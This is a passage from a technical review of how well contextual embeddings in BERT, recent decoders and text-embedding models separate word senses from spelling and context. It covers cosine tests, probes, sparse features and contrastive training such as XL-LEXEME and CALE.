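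*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* looked for such directions by training a linear projection to bring uses with the same sense together and move different senses apart. Reducing BERT's 768 dimensions to 128 left accuracy at choosing a word's sense almost unchanged, at 71.2 percent. But a random projection of the same size scored 69.6 percent, so most of that accuracy didn't depend on finding special directions. The learned projection also helped little in the sentence-joining test, where errors still rose from 2.27 to 7.31 percent.

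### How to tell the two views apart

The decisive test would be to train one linear projection to group words by sense, then apply it to hard triples made from other words. If it got most triples of both kinds right, shared-sentence and synonym-against-homonym, that would show that the vectors contain the sense but raw cosine fails to measure it. If projections worked on the training words but repeatedly failed on new ones, that would suggest that the vectors don't keep sense separate from context in any general, linear form, though a nonlinear method might still recover the sense.

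The same projection has to pass both kinds of triple. A projection that recovered only each word's static entry would do well on shared-sentence triples, while recovering only the sentence's topic could be enough to do well on the other kind. In the illustration, making the whole context part larger or smaller would only change λ, so the projection would still fail on one kind of triple. To pass both, it would have to change the similarities themselves, for example by keeping the information that a sentence is about travel and removing the details of the slot.

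## Testing current language models and text-embedding models

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and other models of 2018 to 2021. Researchers have since run related tests on newer decoders, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and on text-embedding models, which give a whole text one vector. Testing word vectors requires access to a model's internal layers, which many commercial developers keep private. Most of the language models below therefore date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Unlike CALE, none of the tested language models was trained specifically to group words by sense.

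### Two senses of one word

Garcia's easiest comparison uses the same homonym throughout and checks whether its vectors separate by sense. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran a similar test on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A language model wrote ten sentences for each of two senses of every homonym, and linguists checked most of the sentences.

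Ma and colleagues measured similarity in degrees, as 90 minus the angle between two vectors. Their score is

D = (S_same − B_same) − (S_diff − B_diff)

where S_same is the average similarity of two uses with the same sense, S_diff is the average for two uses with different senses, and each B is the similarity of random words from the same sets of sentences. A score of 0 means that the vectors don't reflect the sense. The table gives scores at each model's best layer, with the depth of the best English layer as a percentage of the network.

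| Model | Parameters | English | Depth | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434 million | 25.3 | 50% | 6.8 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 20.8 | 63% | not tested |
| Multilingual DeBERTa | 278 million | 18.0 | 50% | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 13.0 | 88% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 15.8 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 14.8 | 25% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.9 | 19% | 6.7 |
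| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 15.1 | 29% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 14.0 | 29% | 6.9 |

The newer decoders clearly separate the senses of English homonyms early in the network. DeBERTa and the English BERT models do this better than much larger decoders. Ma and colleagues conclude the same about encoders in general, but only five of the ten encoders tested in English beat the largest Llama, and every version of RoBERTa scored below it.

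Crowded vectors may explain some of the low scores. A model whose vectors all lie close together has less room to separate two senses, and subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for this because it doesn't rescale the angles. Random words are about 37 degrees apart on average in RoBERTa's last layer and 62 degrees apart in BERT's, according to Wang and Zhang. Decoders were also at a disadvantage when the informative words came after the homonym.

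Grammar accounts for part of the separation. Scores were higher for homonyms whose senses differ in part of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action, than for homonyms whose senses share a part of speech. The paper's conclusion states the reverse, but its results clearly show this pattern. Multilingual encoders also did worse in English than their English-only counterparts, scoring 18.0 against 24.4 for the base versions of DeBERTa and 14.7 against 18.5 for BERT. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) examines this kind of gap by testing how well cosine distances at each layer predict human ratings of relatedness.

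*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* follows the vectors for two uses of the same word through three decoders. It uses about 160 homonyms and 90 words that have gained a newer technical sense, such as "mouse" and "cloud". The table gives the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two uses of a homonym.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
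|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two uses are furthest apart in the middle layers and closer in the late ones. This is another reason not to rely on a decoder's last layer, although in the Qwen model the distance rises again at the very end.

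These distances are weaker evidence about senses than Ma and colleagues' scores, because the study has no pairs of sentences that use a homonym in the same sense. A word's vector changes with the sentence even when its sense doesn't. As a control, the researchers compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat", and did the same with similar pairs. The median distance in Llama's middle layers was 0.22, well below 0.55, but these pairs also share all their words, which the homonym sentences don't. Some items can't test the sense at all. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder computes the vector for "bank" before it processes "river".

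### Shared spelling against shared meaning

A harder test is whether a model places "coach" the vehicle closer to "bus" than to "coach" the trainer. Ait Hou and Hwa come closest to running this test on newer models. Their ratio R is positive when sharing a spelling raises similarity more than sharing a sense does. The table shows how R changes with depth in five of their models.

| Model | Parameters | First layer | Lowest value | Layer with the lowest value |
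|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.66 | 0.21 | last of 12 |
| ELECTRA | 110 million | 0.69 | 0.25 | 7th of 12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 0.75 | 0.27 | last of 24 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.29 | last of 36 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.91 | 0.25 | 39th of 40 |

Context weakens the influence of spelling considerably, but R stays above zero at every layer. In ELECTRA, an encoder trained to spot replaced words, R rises back to 0.54 by the last layer. R starts higher in the large decoders than in the small models but ends at about the same level in both.

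Ait Hou and Hwa's result for BERT seems to conflict with Garcia's, where English BERT passed 76 percent of the triples that set a synonym against a homonym. The test material could explain the difference, since Garcia's sentences make each sense plain and use close synonyms, while Ait Hou and Hwa took whatever sentences and WordNet synonyms their corpus contained. They also measured cosines inside each layer, not at its output.

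They then tried to remove the influence of spelling. For 62 words, they subtracted the average vector of a synonym from the average vector of the word, which should cancel the shared meaning and leave the difference in form. They found the directions along which these differences varied most and deleted them from the vectors. Deleting 20 directions, at most 1 percent of the total, closed 37 to 51 percent of the similarity gap between synonyms and two senses of one word. Deleting 50 made synonyms the more similar pair.

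This is a step towards the projection that could show whether vectors contain the sense in a form that cosine misses. But 62 differences span at most 62 directions, so deleting the 50 largest removes most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms, whatever the cause. The reversal would be much stronger evidence if it also occurred with words that weren't used to choose the directions. The projection would also have to work for different words in the same sentence, which the experiment doesn't test.

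### Probes as an alternative to cosine

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's vectors. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared probes with cosines on synonyms and antonyms, which are hard to tell apart because antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same sentences. They drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word happy relates to joyful". The probe had to choose among the five classes, so guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

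| Accuracy at the best layer | Pythia, 70 million | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Synonyms were hard to recognise in every model, but the probe identified them far more often than chance. Cosine similarity barely distinguished the relations at all. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, its average was nearly the same for all of them.

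Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent these relations in specific features rather than in overall similarity. Their comparison is somewhat biased against cosine similarity, though, because they computed it for words without any surrounding sentence. Some decoders give the first token of a text enormous values, which alone could have made the similarities uniform.

The probe also had the advantage of reading the average of all the token vectors in a sentence containing both words, so the model could work out the relation while processing them together. The probe's success therefore doesn't show how vectors from two separate sentences are related. Diera and Scherp also tested the Llama probe on a new sentence template. Its accuracy, averaged over layers and relations, fell by 25 percentage points, although accuracy at its best layer held up.

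Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, avoid this problem by taking the two words from different sentences. They used nouns from the sense-labelled corpus SemCor, which gave them 194,674 pairs of synonymous occurrences. The probe scores each relation r with

z_r = uᵀ W_r v

where u and v are the two words' vectors and W_r is a table of learned weights. If the vectors have length 1 and W_r is the identity matrix, the score is simply the cosine. Training can give some dimensions more weight, ignore others, and compare one dimension of u with a different dimension of v. Wang and Zhang's linear classifier could do none of this.

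Cao and colleagues tested a decoder, an encoder and a diffusion model, which is a language model that fills in hidden words over several steps. They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, because such a probe can learn only how common each relation is. Even with a flexible measure and a separate sentence for each word, the vectors represented synonymy and antonymy, which hold in both directions, less clearly than one-way relations such as the one between "robin" and "bird".

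They also measured how much the probe relied on the word and how much on its context. To remove the word, they masked it or, in the decoder, used the previous token's vector. To remove the context, they changed the attention weights so that each token attended only to itself, or equally to every token. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors and measured how much performance fell. The word tended to matter more in the decoder, and the context more in the other two models. This fits the earlier description of word-form bias and context bias as opposite risks, although the finding covers all six relations they tested, not only synonymy.

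Word and context may also combine in ways that the simple sum in the previous section left out. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for such a combination by splitting average vectors into

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

For "walk" as a verb, μ is the overall average, α is what "walk" contributes in any role, β is what verbs share, and γ is what remains for that combination. All six pretrained models tested had a γ part, and it grew through the layers. The contexts are grammatical classes, so the result doesn't establish that γ distinguishes the vehicle sense of "coach". It does show that adding a word part and a context part is too simple a description of these models.

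### Sparse features

Instead of comparing whole vectors by cosine, researchers can also break them into simpler pieces first. They train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few "features" chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature would represent a single concept, and two words with the same sense would share features even if the rest of their vectors differed.

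Diera and Scherp ranked 32,768 features in Llama 3.1 by their weight in a probe and selected the top 256 for each relation. When they inserted the synonymy features into the vectors of unrelated pairs, the probe's answer switched to "synonym" in a net 66 percent of cases. Removing the features from synonym pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 24 percent of cases. The same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But a strong effect on the probe was likely because they had selected the features for their influence on it. They did not test whether the features affect the text the model generates.

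Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 33 percent of the features active for a word in GPT-2, depending on the layer, responded about equally to two of the word's senses. Results were similar with four times as many features. One feature, automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", responded equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". A shared feature, like a high cosine similarity, may therefore reflect shared spelling rather than shared meaning.

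Using only the parts of a vector that differ most between word senses works better than using the whole vector. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers on GPT-2's internal activations to distinguish the senses of 20 ambiguous words. Accuracy was 89.8 percent with the quarter of the units that differed most between senses, compared with 88.3 percent with all the units. The gain is small because a trained classifier can already ignore most irrelevant units, which an ordinary cosine cannot do.

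### Whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3

For whole sentences, the equivalent of synonymy is paraphrase, and similar grammar can bring sentences together much as similar context does with words. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to separate the two influences in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. They had about 2,000 short sentences of each kind, such as:

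| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | We must carefully observe the rules |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |
| Same grammar, different meaning | We can barely see the stars |

To get a vector for a sentence's meaning, they translated it into six languages and averaged the vectors of the translations. The languages differ in words and grammar, so the average should keep mainly the shared meaning. Averaging many English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech gave them a vector for the grammar. They could then remove either one from a sentence vector x:

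x′ = x − (x · t / |t|²) t

Here t is the vector to remove. The formula subtracts the part of x that points in the direction of t.

They compared sentences by their neighbours, not by cosine. For each original, they found the nearest other original and checked how near that sentence's paraphrase was to the first one's paraphrase. With N sentences and neighbour ranks r, their measure is

similarity = 1 − (Σ r + Σ r′) / N²

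where the first sum goes from originals to paraphrases and the second goes the other way. If the two arrangements are unrelated, each rank averages about N/2, so the sums add up to N² and the similarity is 0. If nearest neighbours always match, it is close to 1.

Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers, rose to a high level in the middle layers and did not drop clearly until the last layer. Sentences with the same grammar, compared token by token, were similar throughout the network. Removing the meaning vector greatly reduced paraphrase similarity in the middle layers but hardly affected grammatical similarity. Removing the grammar vector lowered paraphrase similarity somewhat, so the two vectors do not completely separate meaning from grammar.

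The measure compares two arrangements of sentences, so a sentence can be far from its own paraphrase even when the value is high. Acevedo and colleagues tested this closeness separately, using cosine similarity to count how often the correct paraphrase was among the three nearest sentences. They also trained a linear classifier to identify each sentence's grammatical pattern. The table gives the results at the best layer.

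| Removed from the vectors | Grammar identified | Paraphrase in the nearest three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning vector | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's grammar vector | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning vector | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another pattern's grammar vector | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Raw cosines can therefore find paraphrases quite well in a large decoder, and removing the grammar helps. This is an encouraging sign that the right projection could recover meaning from vectors full of other information. But the competing sentences were mostly about unrelated subjects, and the original and its paraphrase often share a word, such as "rules". A near copy with a different meaning, such as "We must carefully change the rules", would be a much harder test.

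### Text-embedding models and rewritten texts

Text-embedding models should do better, because they are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Developers usually compare them on fixed collections of tasks. One common task uses sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A model's score is the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings, multiplied by 100.

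Frank and Afli (*PTEB*, 2025) tested whether rewording the texts changes such scores. They had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model rewrite the texts at test time, and repeated this six times because the rewrites vary. The table gives the average scores on nine English datasets of rated pairs.

| Model | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 |
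| EmbeddingGemma-300m | 69.3 | 67.6 | −1.7 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | −5.1 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 81.5 | 78.8 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | −5.0 |

All five models lost points, but the average change varied by dataset, from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 0.5 on news articles averaging 461 words. Frank and Afli suggest that individual words matter more in short texts. Scores fell by 5.8 points when the task was sorting bank customers' questions by topic, perhaps because the models relied on particular keywords.

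Frank and Afli attribute the losses to shortcuts based on wording and to developers tuning models on well-known benchmarks. The rewriting could also be partly responsible. People rated the original sentences, so if a rewrite changes the meaning slightly, even a perfect model will agree less well with their ratings. Four language models rated how closely the rewrites matched the originals, with averages between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5. People checked samples in eight other languages but no English ones. In Hausa, 13 percent of the sampled pairs received a rating of 0.

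The better models kept about 94 percent of their original score after a rewrite that changed most of the words, which shows that they capture much more than shared vocabulary.

### Names and other shared words

A stricter test lets wording and meaning compete directly. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, give an example with three very short stories:

1. "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food."
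2. "Jelani tenderly inspected the wounded bird and gave it a meal to eat."
3. "Alejandro tracked the injured bird. He used it as his food."

The first two stories have the same plot but different names, while the third keeps the first story's name but ends badly for the bird. In 13 of 14 text-embedding models, the first story was closer to the third than to the second. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the first story's cosine was 0.81 with the third and 0.74 with the second. For an older question-answering model, the cosines were 0.91 and 0.58. Only Google's Gemini model placed the first story closer to the second, with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the third.

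The example doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the third story also repeats "injured", "He" and "food", which the second replaces or omits. Using "Alejandro" in all three stories would show how much of the failure is due to the name.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy's larger experiment isolates the effect of names by taking summaries of films and books and making 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. If names made no difference, every pair of versions would have a cosine similarity of 1. The averages for the film summaries ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, so names clearly affect the vectors. Whether they do serious harm depends on how similar the vectors for two different plots are, but the experiment lacks that baseline. Names are also part of a text's meaning, and a search for news about Belgium should not return articles about France. For comparing plots,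 Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest removing the names before computing the vectors, which improved results on two practical tasks.

PAWS, a dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He published in 2019, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". PTEB instead rewords sentences while keeping their meaning.

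Combining the two would give a sentence-level version of the shared-sentence triple. For each original, a test could include a paraphrase that shares few of its words and a near copy with a different meaning, then count how often the paraphrase is closer to the original. The three stories about the bird already have this form. A useful dataset would need hundreds of such sets, and people would have to check both the paraphrases and the near copies.

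### Good answers and poor cosines

A language model may correctly answer that "coach" means "bus" in a particular sentence even if its vectors for the two words fail a triple test. *Divergent large language model predictions* cites a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues in which models were asked to rate the similarity of ambiguous words in context. The models' ratings agreed moderately well with people's but correlated only weakly with the cosines between the models' own vectors.

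A language model can predict different next words from two vectors with a high cosine, because it doesn't use cosines to choose the word. It multiplies its final vector by a table of weights to get a score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the weights make the first word's score 5 times the first entry and the second word's score 5 times the second entry. The scores are then (5, 0) for the first vector and (0, 5) for the second, so the model gives 99.3 percent probability to a different word in each case.

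*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports a similar pattern in real models. The next-word predictions after a homonym's two uses kept diverging through the last layers, even as the homonym's two vectors moved closer together. The researchers also copied the homonym's vector from one sentence into the other. Copies made in the late layers reproduced about 95 percent of the ten most likely next words from the source sentence.

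Near the top of the network, that result is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the vector the researchers replaced. The middle layers are more informative. Copying one vector there carried over 66 to 79 percent of the predictions for homonyms, compared with 23 to 34 percent in the early layers. The vector evidently holds a lot of information that affects the next word. Not all of it concerns the word's sense, since "the grizzly bear" and "she couldn't bear" also need different grammar after them. The researchers also kept only pairs whose predictions differed.

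A test of embeddings therefore has to measure the vectors, even when the model's answers are correct. A search engine that ranks texts by cosine similarity doesn't benefit from distinctions that appear only when a model writes an answer. Conversely, poor cosine similarities are weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a word.

### Which failures have newer tests, and whether size helps

The newer studies cover some of the older findings much better than others.

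| Older finding | Newest evidence above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT separates a homonym's senses | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, up to 8 billion parameters | The senses separate on average, mostly in early or middle layers |
| Shared spelling can outweigh shared meaning | Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters | It still does on average |
| Different words in the same sentence lie too close together | None | Unknown for these models |
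| Shared words make phrases look similar | Text-embedding models of 2019 to 2025 | Rewording lowers scores, and names affect similarity |

None of these studies checks whether a newer decoder places "bus" closer to "coach" in a different sentence than to "bicycle" in an otherwise identical one, which is the test BERT failed most clearly. None scores Garcia's full set of triples either. The test would be easy to adapt for decoders, since the airport sentences already put the target word last. The matching sentences would need to do the same, so "the coach was badly delayed by roadworks" would become something like "Roadworks badly delayed the coach".

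Model size has had surprisingly little effect on the cosines. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama improved from 14.8 to 16.9 between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then stopped improving, while the three Qwen models did not differ significantly. The influence of spelling fell to about the same level in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as in models a hundred times smaller. The larger Qwen3 text-embedding models were no less sensitive to rewording than the smallest. Rewording lowered scores by 4.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 5.5 at 4 billion and 5.0 at 8 billion. The two larger models still scored higher on the reworded texts, at 78.7 and 79.9 compared with 77.2.

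With trained probes, by contrast, the best accuracy for synonyms rose from 0.49 in the smallest of Diera and Scherp's models to 0.74 in Llama 3.1. The three models also differ in training data and design, so size may not be the only reason for the increase.

Size makes the biggest difference when a model answers in words. Frank and Afli asked versions of Gemma 3 to rate the similarity of sentence pairs and compared the ratings with people's. The correlation, multiplied by 100, was 2 for the model with 270 million parameters, 33 at 1 billion, 73 at 4 billion and 83 at both 12 and 27 billion. On the same original sentences, the largest version's ratings correlated more strongly with people's than the cosine similarities from three of the five text-embedding models did.

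## Training models to group words by sense

When a model's vectors fail these tests, researchers can train it further on examples of which vectors should be close together and which should be far apart. The choice of examples matters because a model can often fit them without representing word senses.

### An early correction with paraphrases

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Retrofitting Contextualized Word Embeddings with Paraphrases* that ELMo's vector for a word can change a lot even when the sentence is only reworded. The cosine distance between "bigger" in "How do I make my arms bigger?" and in the clumsier "How can I make bigger my arms?" was 0.27, slightly more than the 0.26 between "small" and "large" in two unrelated sentences.

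They left ELMo itself unchanged and learned a matrix that transforms each word's input vector. For a word that occurs in both sentences of a paraphrase, training reduces

max(0, d(S₁, S₂) + γ − d(Ŝ₁, Ŝ₂))

where d is the distance between the word's two output vectors, S₁ and S₂ are the paraphrases, and γ is a margin. In the second pair, another sentence containing the word replaces one of the paraphrases. An extra term keeps the matrix close to a rotation, which preserves the angles between input vectors and stops them from collapsing into one.

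The training changed the distances between word embeddings as intended. In test pairs of questions from the website Quora, the average distance between the embeddings of shared words fell from 3.17 to 1.34 in paraphrases and rose from 4.42 to 5.49 in other pairs.

That rise is a problem for word senses, though. The replacement sentence often uses the word in the same sense, so training pushes apart two uses of "bigger" with the same meaning just because their sentences are about different topics. This may suit tasks that compare whole sentences, but it works against the first half of the property under test. The method also never compares different words, and a rotation can't bring the input vectors for "coach" and "bus" closer together.

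### XL-LEXEME and pairs of the same word

Later methods aim at word senses more directly. *MirrorWiC* (2021) needs only raw sentences, while *Injecting Wiktionary to improve token-level contextual representations using contrastive learning* (2024) uses example sentences from Wiktionary. The usual point of comparison is *XL-LEXEME* (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023), which trained the large version of XLM-R on WiC-style pairs in many languages.

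XL-LEXEME puts a marker before and after the target word, runs the sentence through the network and adds up the final vectors of all its tokens. Only the markers indicate which word the resulting vector should represent, so moving them to another word gives that word's vector.

The model processes the two sentences of a training pair separately, with the same parameters. Training then reduces what is known as a contrastive loss:

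L = ½ [y δ² + (1 − y) max(0, m − δ)²], with δ = 1 − cos(u, v)

Here y is 1 if the two uses have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls matching uses together, and the second pushes the others apart until their distance reaches the margin m, which is 0.5 in XL-LEXEME.

Processing the sentences separately also greatly reduces computation. To compare 200 uses of a word from one century with 200 from another, a model that reads sentences in pairs processes 40,000 pairs, while XL-LEXEME processes 400 sentences and compares the vectors. Cassotti and colleagues built it to detect words whose meaning has changed. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.757 with human judgements of change in English and 0.877 in German, but −0.056 in Latin. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) still describes its performance as state of the art. Training on many languages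 may not be necessary, since *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports 0.772 in English for a model trained on English pairs alone.

Two later studies use different training labels. Yadav and Schlechtweg (2025), in *XL-DURel*, trained on graded judgements and found that this also improved yes-or-no decisions. Mujko and Schlechtweg (2026), in *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models*, found that training a model to choose dictionary senses helps it compare two uses of a word, and that training it to compare uses helps it choose senses.

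Most of XL-LEXEME's training pairs repeat one word, but some come from AM2iCo, in which Liu and colleagues paired English words with words in other languages. XL-LEXEME was therefore trained partly to match different words with the same meaning, though never two different English words.

### CALE and pairs of different words

In *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) added synonyms to the training. Their task, Concept Differentiation, is to decide whether two uses of the same word or of different words express the same concept. For example, "distinguish" in "distinguish the different note values" expresses the same concept as "recognize" in "recognize forms and shapes", but "recognize" in "recognize their autonomy" expresses a different one.

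Their dataset, SemCor Pairs for Concept Differentiation, treats each WordNet sense as a concept. It covers 1,902 words, 5,899 concepts and about 70,000 occurrences. The researchers tried to match every occurrence with four others, one of each kind:

| Kind of pair | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same concept | 48,517 | 14,018 |
| Different words, same concept (synonyms) | 15,235 | 4,299 |
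| Same word, different concepts | 43,034 | 12,300 |
| Different words, different concepts | 49,601 | 14,274 |

They reserved 10 percent of the words and 10 percent of the concepts for the test, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising which words go with which concepts. A strict split would discard any occurrence of a reserved word that expresses an unreserved concept, but the three parts of the dataset together contain every occurrence. Some test pairs may therefore involve a familiar word in a new sense, or a new word for a familiar concept.

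The markers and the paired training follow XL-LEXEME, with a margin of 0.7. The loss printed in *CALE* is wrong because it has the cosine similarity where the distance δ should be. This loss takes distances in the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, too. Taken literally, the printed formula would push the embeddings of uses that share a concept towards a right angle, and pull those of different concepts together until their similarity reached 0.7. With the correct formula, two uses at a distance of 0.4 add 0.08 to the loss if they share a concept and 0.045 if they don't. A pair with different concepts adds nothing once its distance reaches 0.7.

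Liétard and Loiseau trained three versions on the English pairs, starting from XLM-R, from XL-LEXEME and from ModernBERT, an English encoder of 2024.

### Results on the test pairs

The researchers classified each pair by comparing its cosine distance with a cut-off fitted on the training and validation data. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on same-concept pairs and its accuracy on different-concept pairs, so guessing scores 50.

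| Model | All pairs | Same word | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, layers 14 to 17 | 70.9 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| XL-LEXEME | 76.7 | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| CALE from XLM-R | 79.3 | 65.9 | 86.4 |
| CALE from ModernBERT | 78.7 | 66.6 | 83.5 |
| CALE from XL-LEXEME | 79.2 | 67.2 | 84.4 |

Training on concepts raised XLM-R's accuracy on different words from 68.4 to 86.4, and on the same word from 59.1 to 65.9. XL-LEXEME had already achieved most of the gain on different words. Liétard and Loiseau suggest that it learned about relations between words by separating the senses of single words, but the translated pairs in AM2iCo could also have contributed.

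The accuracies for the four kinds of pair are more informative. The next table converts them into the percentage of pairs that each model labels "same concept", so a perfect model's row would be 100, 100, 0, 0.

| Model | Same word, same concept | Synonyms | Same word, different concepts | Different words and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, layers 14 to 17 | 84.6 | 39.5 | 69.6 | 4.5 |
| XL-LEXEME | 89.7 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
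| CALE from XLM-R | 89.1 | 73.1 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
| CALE from ModernBERT | 87.2 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 1.1 |
| CALE from XL-LEXEME | 87.2 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement on pairs of different words comes from recognising synonyms, because XLM-R already rejected 95.5 percent of the unrelated pairs. Separating the senses of one word remains hard. When a pair uses the same word in two different senses, the best version of CALE still puts both uses in the same concept 56 percent of the time.

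The two tables give slightly different results for CALE from XLM-R. Averaging the accuracies by kind gives 63.6 on same-word pairs rather than 65.9, and about 77.9 overall rather than 79.3. XL-LEXEME's figures match in both tables, so CALE's overall lead over it may be closer to 1 point than to 2.6. CALE's gain over untrained XLM-R is large in either case.

### Synonyms against two senses of one word

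Before training, XLM-R showed word-form bias, placing two different senses of one word closer together (average cosine distance 0.130) than synonyms (0.157). After training, synonyms were closer, at 0.269 compared with 0.343 for the different senses. None of the untrained models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested had synonyms closer together than different senses, on average, at any layer.

However, averages can hide a lot of overlap. If the distances in both groups are roughly normally distributed with the same spread, the percentages in the table imply that a random synonym pair is closer than a random pair of uses of the same word in different senses about 59 percent of the time in CALE, compared with 29 percent in XLM-R and 52 percent in XL-LEXEME. Training has shifted CALE from grouping words mainly by spelling to grouping them slightly more by meaning.

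Some of the remaining errors are probably due to the labels. WiC excludes WordNet's near-identical senses, but Liétard and Loiseau kept them. If two uses of a verb mean nearly the same thing but have different labels, the training pushes them apart and the test penalises a model for keeping them together. They looked for this effect by comparing the cosines with WordNet's measure of how close two senses are. The correlation was only 0.2, so close senses explain little of the variation, at least by that rough measure. Scoring CALE on homonyms alone would show much better how many of the errors are real.

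The fine distinctions also affect the clusters. Liétard and Loiseau computed a silhouette score, which compares each occurrence's distance to other occurrences of the same concept with its distance to the nearest other concept. The score is close to 1 for tight, separate clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. XLM-R's middle layers scored −0.064, and the three CALE models scored −0.041, 0.003 and 0.042. Training put synonyms closer together on average, but the concepts still overlap heavily.

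### Results on CoSimLex

CoSimLex provides a test on other data. It contains human ratings of how similar two words are when they appear in the same passage, with each pair rated in two passages. The table gives correlations with these ratings and with the change in a pair's rating between the two passages.

| Measure | Model | English | Finnish | Croatian | Slovene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | XLM-R, layers 14 to 17 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
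| | XL-LEXEME | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | CALE from XLM-R | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Rating | XLM-R, layers 14 to 17 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | XL-LEXEME | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | CALE from XLM-R | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

CALE does better than XLM-R throughout, even in languages its extra training didn't include. The gains in English are modest, and the difference isn't statistically significant for changes in rating. The Finnish results are based on only 24 word pairs.

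CoSimLex also shows that the markers have some effect. CALE receives the same passage twice, with the markers around a different word each time. If the markers had no effect, the two vectors would be nearly identical for every pair, and their cosines couldn't correlate with the human ratings. But a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. The cosines could all lie between 0.97 and 0.99 and still rank the pairs in the same order as the ratings.

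### Why the scores don't show that context bias is gone

In CALE's test, the pairs of different words with different concepts are unrelated words, usually from unrelated sentences. None is like "bus" and "bicycle" in the same airport sentence. As with Wang and Zhang's random pairs, a model could tell many of these pairs from synonyms by topic and grammar alone.

This is a serious concern for CALE because each of its vectors is an average over the whole sentence. In Garcia's experiment, plain sentence averages passed only about a fifth of the shared-sentence triples. CALE's markers and training may overcome this, but the published scores can't show whether they do.

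Liu and colleagues recommend running their masking check, which hides the target words, on every new dataset and measuring people's scores on the same input. If CALE still scored near 86 on different words when trained and tested this way, the surrounding sentences alone would be enough to solve the task.

A stricter test would use the shared-sentence triple, marking "bus" and "bicycle" in the airport sentence and "coach" in the sentence about roadworks. Comparing CALE's pass rate with XLM-R's on the same triples would show whether the training reduced context bias.

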